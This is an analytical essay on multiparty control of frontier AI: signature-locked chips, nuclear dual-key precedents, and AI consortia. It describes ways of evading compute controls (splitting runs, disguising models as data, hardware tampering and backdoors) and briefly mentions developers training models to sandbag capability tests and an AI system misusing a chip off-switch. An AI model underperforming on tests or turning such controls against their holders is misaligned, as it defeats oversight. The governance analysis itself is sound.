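Petrie and colleagues describe chips that require signatures for a specific training run, and Petrie and Aarne give a protocol for linking chips into a cluster. Combining the two, the run might go like this:

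1. The company lists the chips it wants to use and which of them will exchange data. It adds the purpose and size of the run, and fingerprints of the code and training data.
2. The states review the request. Three of them sign an approval that names the chips, the maximum number of operations and an expiry date.
3. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures and obtains the public keys of the chips to which it may send data.
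4. It creates a random session key and sends an encrypted copy to each of those chips.
5. The chips encrypt everything they send one another. A chip that isn't on the list can't read the traffic, so the company can't quietly add it to the run.
6. The guarantee processors count operations and halt the run if it reaches the limit.

Encryption would use a fairly small share of the chips' computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 3% for encrypting the fast links between neighbouring H100 chips and about 0.5% for the slower links to the wider network.

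The company might still try to pass off one large run as several small ones that need no approval. A single chip can't detect this, because it does much the same arithmetic either way. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a history to the data. Whenever a chip sends results, it includes a list of the chips that contributed to them and the number of operations each has performed. The receiving chip merges this list with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip.

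For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. The merged list has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

Chips count as part of the same run if results from one have reached another, even if the company labels their work as separate jobs. But the chips have no record of the computation behind data from outside, so a company could save a half-trained model, bring it back disguised as training data, and restart the count from zero. To prevent this, the chips could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had confirmed its origin or it was already several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate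 that with a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months. Honest companies would also have to wait before training on new data that no auditor had checked.

### Approvals, standing rules and licences

Signing each run is only one way for keyholders to use these chips.

| What the keyholders sign | What they decide | What happens if they do nothing |
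|---|---|---|
| A single run | Whether this run may start | It doesn't start |
| Standing rules | What any of the chips may do | The old rules apply until they expire |
| An operating licence | Whether particular chips may keep working | The chips stop, slow down or fall back on a few basic tasks |

Approving runs one at a time lets keyholders consider things a chip can't measure, such as a company's safety record. But it also lets them favour their friends and requires them to learn a good deal about every run.

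Standing rules apply equally to everyone, and the chips can enforce them without revealing what a company is training. But the rules have to be precise enough for a machine to check. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, a rule that would require automatic tests at intervals during training and halt the run if the model became too capable. They acknowledge that developers might train a model to do badly on the tests, and that nobody has a reliable defence against this.

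Rules could also cover deployment. The chips could release a powerful model only in encrypted form, and only to other approved FlexHEG chips that run it with specified safeguards. Unlike a split decryption key, this would also protect the weights while the model is in use.

An operating licence is a signed permission with an expiry date. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block an order to stop but can't forge a renewal. Licences can also force owners to install new rules by specifying the oldest version a chip may use. Staff can deliver licences by any means, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. With three-month licences, though, an owner can put off a new rule for up to three months.

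In the example, the states could approve the run for only one month at a time. They could then stop it partway through if early tests looked alarming. They could also threaten to stop it for unrelated reasons after the company had spent heavily on a half-trained model.

A chip need not stop altogether when its licence expires. In one RAND scheme, it would slow to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent minimum set of permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. It might allow any work on small clusters and the use of models that the authorities had approved as safe. Services that relied on those models could then continue while the keyholders negotiated renewal. However, nobody could withdraw the permission if an approved model later proved dangerous.

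Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even an AI system pursuing its own aims, could use an off-switch for chips to disable computing infrastructure. Requiring several signatures doesn't remove this danger. If renewing a licence takes three signatures out of five, an attacker who disables three of the signing systems can make every licence lapse.

Governments may also refuse to buy chips that foreigners can switch off. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states could see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and offer a milder version in which the chips only produce evidence of what they have done. Other parties would then have a right to inspect, but no power to stop the chips from running.

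### How far off these chips are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs is the only one that gets no rating above speculative. Ansari reports that no prototype exists and lists open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

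Petrie and colleagues, by contrast, are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", although early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. The two views are closer than they sound, because the speculative rating applies to an arrangement among several parties, whereas Petrie and colleagues are mainly confident in a device. Ansari rates FlexHEG's ability to produce trustworthy records one step above speculative, among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and quotes Petrie and colleagues' confidence without disputing it.

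Checking several signatures is the easy part, and Petrie and Aarne set out the logic in a page of pseudocode. Some of Ansari's questions have partial answers. Threshold signatures would help with managing the keys, and a three-of-five rule would help when some signatories don't respond. The signature check would add almost no time to a four-month run, though the review before it could take weeks. Better engineering won't settle who the signatories should be, because that is a political problem.

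The signatories don't yet have a device they could trust inside a rival's data centre. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing FlexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use. This can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but it doesn't stop the chip. Nvidia's H100 already checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it has counters for operations. Ansari points out that the counters were meant for debugging, and that the security features protect cloud customers from one another but do little against an owner who tampers with the hardware.

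Petrie and Aarne expect chipmakers to need one to four years to add the device to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work. If engineers can easily fit the device to existing machines, the first deployments could come within two to four years.

Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. These figures come from an earlier study that Aarne co-wrote, so the agreement between Ansari and Aarne is weaker evidence than it looks.

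Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030. But they estimate that a chipmaker starting work in April 2025 could not have made built-in devices standard at the frontier before the end of 2028. Companies also have little legal reason to hurry, because the European, American and British policies that Ansari reviews have relied on developers' own figures for the computation they use, with no independent technical check.

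### Old chips and secret factories

Every AI chip sold in the meantime can run without anybody's signature. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. Owners would send some chips back for refitting and register the rest for inspection. They think this could cover most existing chips quite easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them and keep them in large data centres.

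They concede that proving no government had a secret data centre would be very hard, especially since governments can make companies falsify records. They would probably exempt gaming chips because they believe nobody could collect enough for a large cluster without attracting attention. That belief is less reassuring if developers learn to train frontier models across many scattered sites.

A state with its own chip factories could also make new chips without the lock. There are few factories to watch. According to a count that Ansari cites, fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 could make chips below 14 nanometres, a measure of how advanced the manufacturing process is. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors visit the plants and keep a register of important chipmaking machines, while intelligence agencies looked for secret plants. These measures might reveal that a country was making unlocked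 chips, but the locks themselves could not prevent it. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, because other countries, China above all, are trying to build their own advanced chip industries and could succeed in about the time it takes to develop the locks.

### Tampering and backdoors

Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably break into the best secure cases available today, though they can't say how much each break-in would cost. They found only four devices on sale with the highest American security rating for such cases.

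Ansari argues that breakable cases may be enough if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later, because altering chips one at a time is too laborious for an attacker who needs thousands of them. International nuclear inspections work on a similar principle. Ansari's argument is a good one about secret training runs, but it doesn't help much against theft, because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device.

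States would also worry about a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever designed the device bypass it or spy on its users. Aarne and Petrie mention longstanding speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They want the designs to be public, and they want experts from rival states to question every choice in them.

If that isn't enough, two rival blocs could each design and make their own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested cases. Anyone exploiting a backdoor in one processor would still have to get past the other. Countries outside the blocs would only have to trust that the two blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI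 chip. But Petrie and Aarne warn that more processors also create more opportunities for sabotage. A bloc could disable its rival's chips by making its own processor produce a different output.

Someone could also alter a sound design at the factory. Aarne and Petrie would place cameras and representatives of each bloc in the plants, and assign finished devices at random to testing centres and customers. A saboteur would then find it hard to steer altered chips to a chosen buyer. Testers would also examine a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, in great detail. If *n* devices are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

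1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The chance of catching at least one faulty device is about 63% if there are 1,000 of them and 95% if there are 3,000, but only 10% if there are 100 and 0.1% if there is one. These figures also assume that testers would recognize a faulty device. As with tampering, random inspection is much better at exposing the large-scale cheating needed for a secret training run than at finding a single altered chip that could leak a model.

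### What a chip can't tell about its work

Even a perfectly secure guarantee processor could not detect what people intend to do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for flaws in software. The computation is the same whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

It can be hard to tell what kind of computation is taking place. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. A developer might also train several specialist models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a more capable system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single large model, and would lower the limits to account for such combinations.

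Requiring signatures above a certain number of operations avoids some of these difficulties, since the chips only have to count operations and people can judge the danger. But fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original computation, according to research that Ansari cites. For the model in the example, that is less than 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a twentieth of the level at which three states have to sign.

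The keyholders could lower the limit, but they would then have to review many harmless jobs. A better solution would be for the chips to run a powerful model only in versions that the keyholders had approved, so that a fine-tuned copy would need new signatures. A new system prompt still wouldn't need them unless the rules specified the exact text, because the guarantee processor would otherwise treat it as ordinary input.

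## Dual-key control of nuclear weapons shared between allies

Nobody has yet built AI chips that require signatures from several governments to run, but allied governments have shared control of nuclear weapons. Under a dual-key arrangement, one ally operates the missile and the other controls the warhead, so a launch requires both. Declassified records show how well this worked and what one ally could do if the other ignored the arrangement.

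### Thor and Jupiter

Between 1959 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles at 20 air stations. Britain owned the missiles, while the United States owned and controlled the warheads. A 1958 agreement made any launch a joint decision of the two governments. William Rodgers, a former defence minister, said in a parliamentary debate that an American key activated the warhead and a British key activated the missile (Hansard, 1983), so neither country was supposed to be able to launch alone.

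The United States made similar arrangements for 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. In *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a State Department observer describes the launch sites after visiting them that April. Each had three missiles standing upright with warheads attached, ready to launch within 15 minutes. An American officer in the control van wore three keys, one for each missile. The crew needed these keys to fuel the missiles and prepare them for firing. Another officer, apparently from the host country (censors have removed the nationality), knew the combination of a safe that held a launch key. He was to take it out only after an authenticated order from SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe.

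NATO still shares nuclear weapons, but in a different form. The United States keeps custody of bombs at bases in several European countries, and some allies provide aircraft and pilots to deliver them in a war. The American president would have to release the bombs, and the ally's government would have to order its pilots to fly. An ally could refuse to send its own aircraft, but the United States could still attack with its own bombers.

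| Arrangement | Delivery system | Warhead | What the ally could physically withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain, 1959–63 | British | American | The launch |
| Jupiter in Italy and Turkey, early 1960s | Host country's | American | The launch |
| Cruise missiles in Britain, from 1983 | American | American | Only the help of British guards |
| NATO bombs today | Ally's aircraft | American | Its aircraft and pilots |

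### "Fictional" custody

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons unless war broke out. Officials had given Congress the impression that the warheads would stay under a separate American lock until an attack, according to *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 press report. Within months, the Defense Department had mounted some of them on allied weapons.

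In late 1960, five members of Congress visited more than 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their report reached President Kennedy in February 1961. In an accompanying letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental explosions. It identified the Jupiter bases as a particular problem.

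Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) retells a story Agnew told years later. At one airbase he saw German fighter-bombers already loaded with American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The sentry wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

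Little had changed by the 1962 inspection. At the Jupiter sites, the host country's troops guarded the gate and the missiles. The Americans on patrol were "custodians" who carried pistols only to protect themselves. They could not reach a warhead unless the host country's crew lowered the missile. The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic", although the United States had told the Soviet Union that its custody was exclusive.

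At a German airbase, one American custodian stood beside each armed aircraft, next to a German guard with a machine pistol. The guard took the place of the second American under the two-person rule for the bombs. He was supposed to watch the custodian, so the arrangement protected the bomb from a rogue American but not from the German air force. The observer concluded that allied forces could "easily help themselves" to the armed weapons and that the United States had no effective overall plan to stop them.

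As an observer complained, the most dangerous areas of one Jupiter base had the weakest safeguards. The Americans firmly controlled the storage area, but it rarely held any warheads and had nothing to launch them with.

### A lock that needs a number from elsewhere

Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until there was a plan for locking them. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, says it had already developed a suitable device in 1960. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. These locks were the first permissive action links. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that the programme needed an extra $23.3 million.

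A memo from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, explained how they would work. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs would temporarily have a simpler combination lock over the socket for an essential plug. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the last:

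1. to stop a single disturbed person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against the first danger and would deter the third. He left the legal question to others. He wrote that the fourth aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and that such a design needed more research.

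A formal agreement makes seizing a weapon a breach of trust, and a guard makes it risky. But an ally that has decided to fight may accept both the breach and the risk, and can overpower the guard in minutes. A lock's value depends heavily on who knows the number that opens it. If the number is kept away from the base, the lock doesn't depend on anyone's courage or good faith there. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the number, even the American custodian beside the weapon. Giving it to the custodian would keep the weapon as ready for use as before, but anyone who seized the weapon would then only have to force the custodian to reveal the number.

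If the number that unlocks a weapon is kept far away, the weapon is useless when the message doesn't get through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready. Even the committee that had pushed for the locks worried about fitting them to every weapon before anyone had experience of using them.

A holder with enough time and expertise can also defeat a lock. The 1962 observer considered a combination lock for the Jupiters and thought it would only delay a determined user, who, once rid of the American officer, could still get at the electrical circuit and launch. For a weapon on an allied base, the delay was still valuable because the United States could use it to negotiate, send troops or destroy the missile.

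These locks turned the American veto from a legal one into a technical one. They gave the host country no additional control, so they were not themselves a form of joint control. The host could still veto the weapons' use because the missiles, aircraft and crews were its own.

### A key or a promise for Britain

In 1979 NATO decided to place 464 American cruise missiles in five European countries, 160 of them in Britain. This time the United States would own and operate the missiles as well as the warheads. Britain would rely on a 1952 communiqué, which said that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments.

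In an early exchange (Hansard, 1981), the Conservative MP Tony Marlow asked whether Britain would have physical control. The defence minister, Peter Blaker, repeated the joint-decision formula, and Marlow complained that this did not answer his question. In the 1983 debate, the Liberal MP David Penhaligon said that a maverick president could fire the missiles whatever the British government did, and he wanted the prime minister to have a physical "No". Rodgers asked whether "use of bases" even covered launching a missile, since the Thor agreement had explicitly mentioned launches. Blaker would not explain the details, but said that every new government had examined the arrangements and found them satisfactory.

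Blaker also said that Britain could have had a dual key if it had bought the missiles and provided the crews. That would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds and required well over 1,000 extra servicemen. Rodgers doubted that Britain needed to buy the missiles, and Blaker admitted that the government had not raised the matter again with Washington. In a written answer in April 1983, Blaker said that the government had considered a dual key and rejected it in December 1979 (Hansard, 1983).

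In private, ministers worried more about the alliance than about money. The UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983) contains the minutes of a meeting that Margaret Thatcher chaired on 8 March. Ministers thought that missiles needing British consent would deter the Soviet Union less. They feared that asking for a key at this stage would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain the United States, when the missiles were meant to tie the United States to Europe's defence. They also feared that Italy would then want a key and that NATO's whole plan might collapse. American officials were already uneasy that British ministers had begun to say "joint control" instead of "joint decision".

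The ministers found it hardly conceivable that a president would ignore the understanding. If he expected Britain to refuse, he could use one of the many weapons under sole American control. This is a fair reason to think nobody would fire missiles from Britain against its will. But it also means that a British key could have blocked a launch from Britain without preventing an American nuclear attack.

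They also discussed a compromise in which the prime minister's consent would be sent to the base separately, through British channels, and an order to fire would not be valid until that consent arrived. This would have been a stronger safeguard than a promise between leaders, because the crews would have known if consent was missing, but a weaker one than a lock, because an American crew could have fired anyway.

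The missiles were mobile, so control over moving them mattered as well as control over launching them. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, told Parliament that they could not leave their bases without the prime minister's agreement, according to Hansard's *Cruise missiles*. The Americans wanted NATO's supreme commander in Europe to be free to disperse the missiles in an emergency so that they would survive an attack. UK Cabinet minutes show that ministers accepted this on 28 March, on the understanding that the prime minister had given her consent in advance. Heseltine proposed ordering RAF officers travelling with the missiles to report any dispersal at once, so that the government could try to have it reversed. The Americans would not be told about this order.

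British troops were due to make up as much as two-thirds of the force guarding the American missiles, and ministers noted that in practice the Americans could not deploy the missiles without the RAF's help. In 1983 ministers hoped this role would give Britain some influence over the missiles, much as allied guards had weakened America's formal custody of its warheads in 1962.

That July the government announced that the missiles would not be launched without the prime minister's agreement, as NZPA-Reuter's *'Dual key' for U.K. cruises* reported. The first missiles arrived in November without a British key. No president ever asked to fire them, so the promise was never tested.

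### Warheads and model weights

Because a warhead is a single object, an American custodian who could see one knew that nobody else had it, and officials could count the whole stockpile. Model weights can be copied, so someone guarding them can't know that nobody else has them. If a readable copy exists elsewhere, a keyholder who refuses consent can block one copy while its partner uses another. Britain would have been in the same position with a key to the cruise missiles, since the United States could have used other weapons.

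Copying also makes delay less valuable. The German airbase had to be able to bring in 50 more guards within 20 minutes, so a lock that held for an hour could have given them time to recapture a weapon. Once someone has taken a copy of a model, there is usually nothing to recapture. A lock that holds for two years would still help, because the model would be two years old by the time the thief could use it, but it might still be dangerous.

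Model weights are easier to protect in storage than in use. Encryption protects stored weights much better than the locks of 1962 protected weapons, because an encrypted file has no circuit for an expert to bypass. Once the model is running, though, its weights are protected much as the Jupiter missiles were, at best by a physical barrier in a building that belongs to the party it is supposed to stop.

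Two officers can guard a nuclear weapon that may never be used and wait for one explicit order, but keyholders can't approve each use of a deployed AI model. They would have to consent in advance, much as the British government did to emergency dispersal. Such consent needs narrow limits and an expiry date, or it may gradually replace the decisions it was meant to support.

The greatest difference concerns redirection. The host country's key holder could stop a Jupiter from launching but had no say over its target. American officers at SHAPE calculated the targets, and the observer assumed that nobody at the sites knew how to enter new ones. This protected the missiles from misuse in a local conflict, but he noted that the aircraft and the army's weapons had no such safeguard. He thought even the State Department would need a right to review targets to have a real voice in the programme.

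In the same way, if a key controlled only whether a model runs, whoever can edit the model's instructions or fine-tune it would decide its purpose. Keyholders would need a separate right to approve those changes.

The 1962 locks made nuclear weapons safer, but they strengthened the country that held the codes, not its allies. Similarly, if one government or chipmaker held the codes for jointly operated AI chips, the other parties would face a technical barrier to using the model and would have only a promise that the code holder would consult them.

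Britain's experience suggests that a dual key is easiest to get early. In 1979 Britain could have paid for one. By 1983 ministers feared that even asking would damage the alliance and put American help with Britain's own nuclear missiles at risk. States that want more than a promise about a shared AI system would do well to agree on who holds the keys before they depend on the partner that runs it.

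## Consortia and vetoes over training and release

States that want to agree on who controls an AI system before they depend on one another could form a consortium, which its members own and govern together. Members pay for shares, and their shares usually determine their votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so a member with more than half the votes can make them alone. To protect the other members, the founding agreement lists reserved matters, which need a larger majority. If that majority is two-thirds, a member needs more than a third of the votes to block a reserved matter alone.

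Votes give members little control if one member keeps the technology in its own buildings and can continue without the others, so the agreement also has to settle who has custody of it. The terms for leaving matter too, because a member that can take its money, staff or equipment elsewhere has influence beyond its votes, but only while the others need them.

### INTELSAT's shrinking American majority

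INTELSAT, which built and ran the first global network of communications satellites, inspired the plan to split a model's weights among nine countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how voting in INTELSAT worked.

In 1962 the American government set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the satellite network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Later members could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share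 could never fall below 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could delay a budget for two months, but they couldn't stop it if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

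The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology, so they accepted these terms. In return, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later, when everyone expected its lead to be smaller. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the network, and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

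By then the United States had already secured the decision it cared about most, which was to put the satellites in geostationary orbit. Satellites there stay above one point on the Earth and need only simple ground stations, so the network could serve poor countries and American forces abroad. The telephone company AT&T had been planning a different system, mainly for rich countries. The United States gave up later influence in exchange for control at the start, and Forethought thinks the country might accept a similar bargain over AI.

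That bargain would be riskier for the allies this time. The United States used its early majority over satellites to choose an orbit, but with AI it might hold a majority the whole time the members are building the first system able to do most human work. The promise to renegotiate was also easier to believe when the American lead was shrinking. Forethought concedes that if American dominance in AI grows over time, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

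INTELSAT's members also eventually had alternatives to it. They built regional satellites in the 1980s and relied more on fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and INTELSAT became a private company in 2001. A country that had given up its own frontier training to join an AI consortium might find it much harder to leave.

### URENCO and the centrifuge secrets

INTELSAT gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium, has to be much more careful about sharing its technology, because the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs.

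In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of URENCO, and two German energy companies own the rest. The three governments supervise the technology separately through a Joint Committee and must approve any transfer to another country, so owning shares does not give anyone the right to pass it on. URENCO's plant in New Mexico uses the centrifuges as "black boxes", so the United States gets enriched uranium from them without learning how to build them.

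These controls did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. From 1972 to 1975 he worked in Amsterdam for FDO, a subcontractor of URENCO's Dutch partner, where he helped translate German designs for an advanced centrifuge. He took design information and supplier names back to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

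Khan didn't need the vote of any of the three governments. The treaty governed transfers by the governments and their company, and he worked for a firm two contracts away from them. An AI consortium that hired a company to build its models, as Forethought proposes, would likewise depend on the staff of that company and its suppliers. Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn the designs into enriched uranium, whereas stolen model weights would be ready to run.

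CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a founding convention that rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Its members therefore share control over a budget and expensive machines, with no comparable secret to protect. Some people want a "CERN for AI", but Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the comparison fails because frontier AI has so many military uses.

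### Who would vote, and on what

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would bring together the United States and eight allies. Belfield proposes a US-led project that includes allies and companies, alongside national regulation, an international inspectorate and an agreement on chip exports. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized countries that have talent and computers but can't reach the frontier alone. It would include neither the United States nor China.

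| Plan | Who decides | What needs the members' consent | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not settled | All training above a computing limit | The consortium, at a guarded site |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries, by weighted vote | Deployment, release of weights, basic goals and other major decisions | The nine founders, each with an encrypted part |
| US-led allied project | The US government, after consulting allies | Nothing, but allies can leave | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies in member countries |
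| Bridge-power partnership | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states | Not settled | For the founders to decide |

MAGIC would have the widest powers and the vaguest rules for using them. Its members would ban all outside training runs above a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations, which is one-twentieth of what GPT-4 took by Belfield's figures. They would have cloud companies enforce the ban, but they don't specify how the members would vote. A later version of the plan, in *Taking control* (2023), would let development go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. That judgment would depend on which leaders and experts count and how many of them must agree.

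Belfield considers several voting systems for the US-led project, including consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution. He expects Washington to reject them all because they could lead to gridlock or leave it outvoted. Instead, the project would notify or consult the allies, who could complain or withdraw. Their role would be advisory, with the threat of withdrawal as leverage, but that threat would be much weaker once the project had a finished model.

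The other parts of Belfield's scheme contain firmer vetoes. A national regulator could refuse to approve a training run or a release. Countries that didn't meet the inspectorate's standards couldn't import the most advanced chips, and those chips might eventually need several parties' signatures before they could start a frontier run. But each regulator's veto would belong to one government and apply only in that country.

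Forethought's plan has the most detailed list of reserved matters. Besides deployment and the release of weights, it covers the choice of company to build the system, the transfer of intellectual property, the exclusion of members, changes to the treaty, and limits on the system's goals, such as preventing it from being loyal to one country or person. A member would need the project's approval to train its own model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors would have to be able to check that the model wasn't acquiring the ability to automate much of AI research.

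The allies' veto depends on a clause that is missing from the draft treaty, possibly by oversight. Forethought's main text requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders for major decisions, but the treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought all 23% of the equity set aside for later investors, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone.

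### Where the weights would go

Belfield gives two options for sharing a finished model. The project could keep the weights and let users in member countries send it requests, or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies, which could fine-tune them for local use. He compares the transfer to shipping enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure that licence holders didn't copy the model or give it dangerous abilities. The project could cut a member off at any time if it kept the weights. Transferring them would give that member more independence but also create another complete copy that someone could steal or misuse.

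Abecassis and colleagues use licensing as their example, but leave the founders to choose whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly. Open release would end the members' joint control over the model, so a partnership that hadn't agreed in advance whether to allow it could face its most important dispute after the model was built.

Their partnership would also differ from the other plans by giving the bridge powers a system of their own, not a veto over American or Chinese systems. They could use their system if a foreign supplier cut them off, and it might strengthen their position in negotiations. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the bridge powers would still depend on American-designed chips.

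### Slowness, theft and a reason to join

A body that has to consult several governments might be too slow for a technology that changes every few months, but INTELSAT is an encouraging precedent. Negotiators signed the interim agreements within two years of the American law that started the project, and the network reached every continent five years later. They moved quickly by keeping the group small and postponing the hardest questions, which then took about four years to settle, from the first conference in 1969 until the definitive agreements took effect.

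Abecassis and colleagues would have member states supervise the partnership but leave daily decisions to its appointed leaders. This should help, but the members give up some control with each decision they delegate. Forethought also argues that being able to slow down is a benefit, because a project far enough ahead of its rivals could pause for months at a dangerous moment. The members could do this only if they had kept the lead and could agree on when to pause.

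Putting all advanced AI in one place would also create a single target. A thief would need to succeed only once, and anyone who took over the project would have no rival with comparable AI. The usual reply is that one site is easier to guard than many. MAGIC would keep its most sensitive systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and vet them strictly, and might be located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this much centralization could hold back safety research. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be somewhat less secure.

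A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea. Belfield takes the worry seriously, citing Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and British citizen who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. But he notes that several other atomic spies were Americans, and that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies. He thinks an allied project would be less secure than a purely American one but more secure than private companies.

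His answer to the danger of capture is less convincing. He accepts that his plan could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and hopes that involving several governments would make misuse less likely. Yet the American government would make the final decisions, run the security and have the computers on its soil. The allies could object publicly, which has some value, but they would have little to withhold from a government that had decided to seize the project.

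The leading country also seems to have little reason to join. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and could carry on alone. Forethought replies that the United States could also have built the satellite network alone in the 1960s, but chose not to because a shared network was better propaganda against the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

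America's allies have more to offer now. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures the chips. Allied governments could promise the United States priority for supplies, or threaten to withhold them or build a rival system. They could also share the cost, which Belfield thinks may reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But he calls a project without the United States a second-best choice, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

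This leverage would matter most if American leaders expected AI to improve explosively within a few years. Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity was, in which case the main attraction would be cheaper access to chips and money. Belfield ranks an allied project first for legitimacy and safety but last for feasibility, behind private companies and an American national project. The plans seem more acceptable to Washington the less control they give other countries. Under Belfield's plan, allies can only leave, while under Forethought's they can block a short list of decisions. Hausenloy and colleagues, whose consortium would need the widest agreement, set political feasibility aside.

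### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, tried to share a veto over the release of AI models. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said he had heard that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that those tests had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some small tests had included an early version of the model, which the board had not reviewed beforehand.

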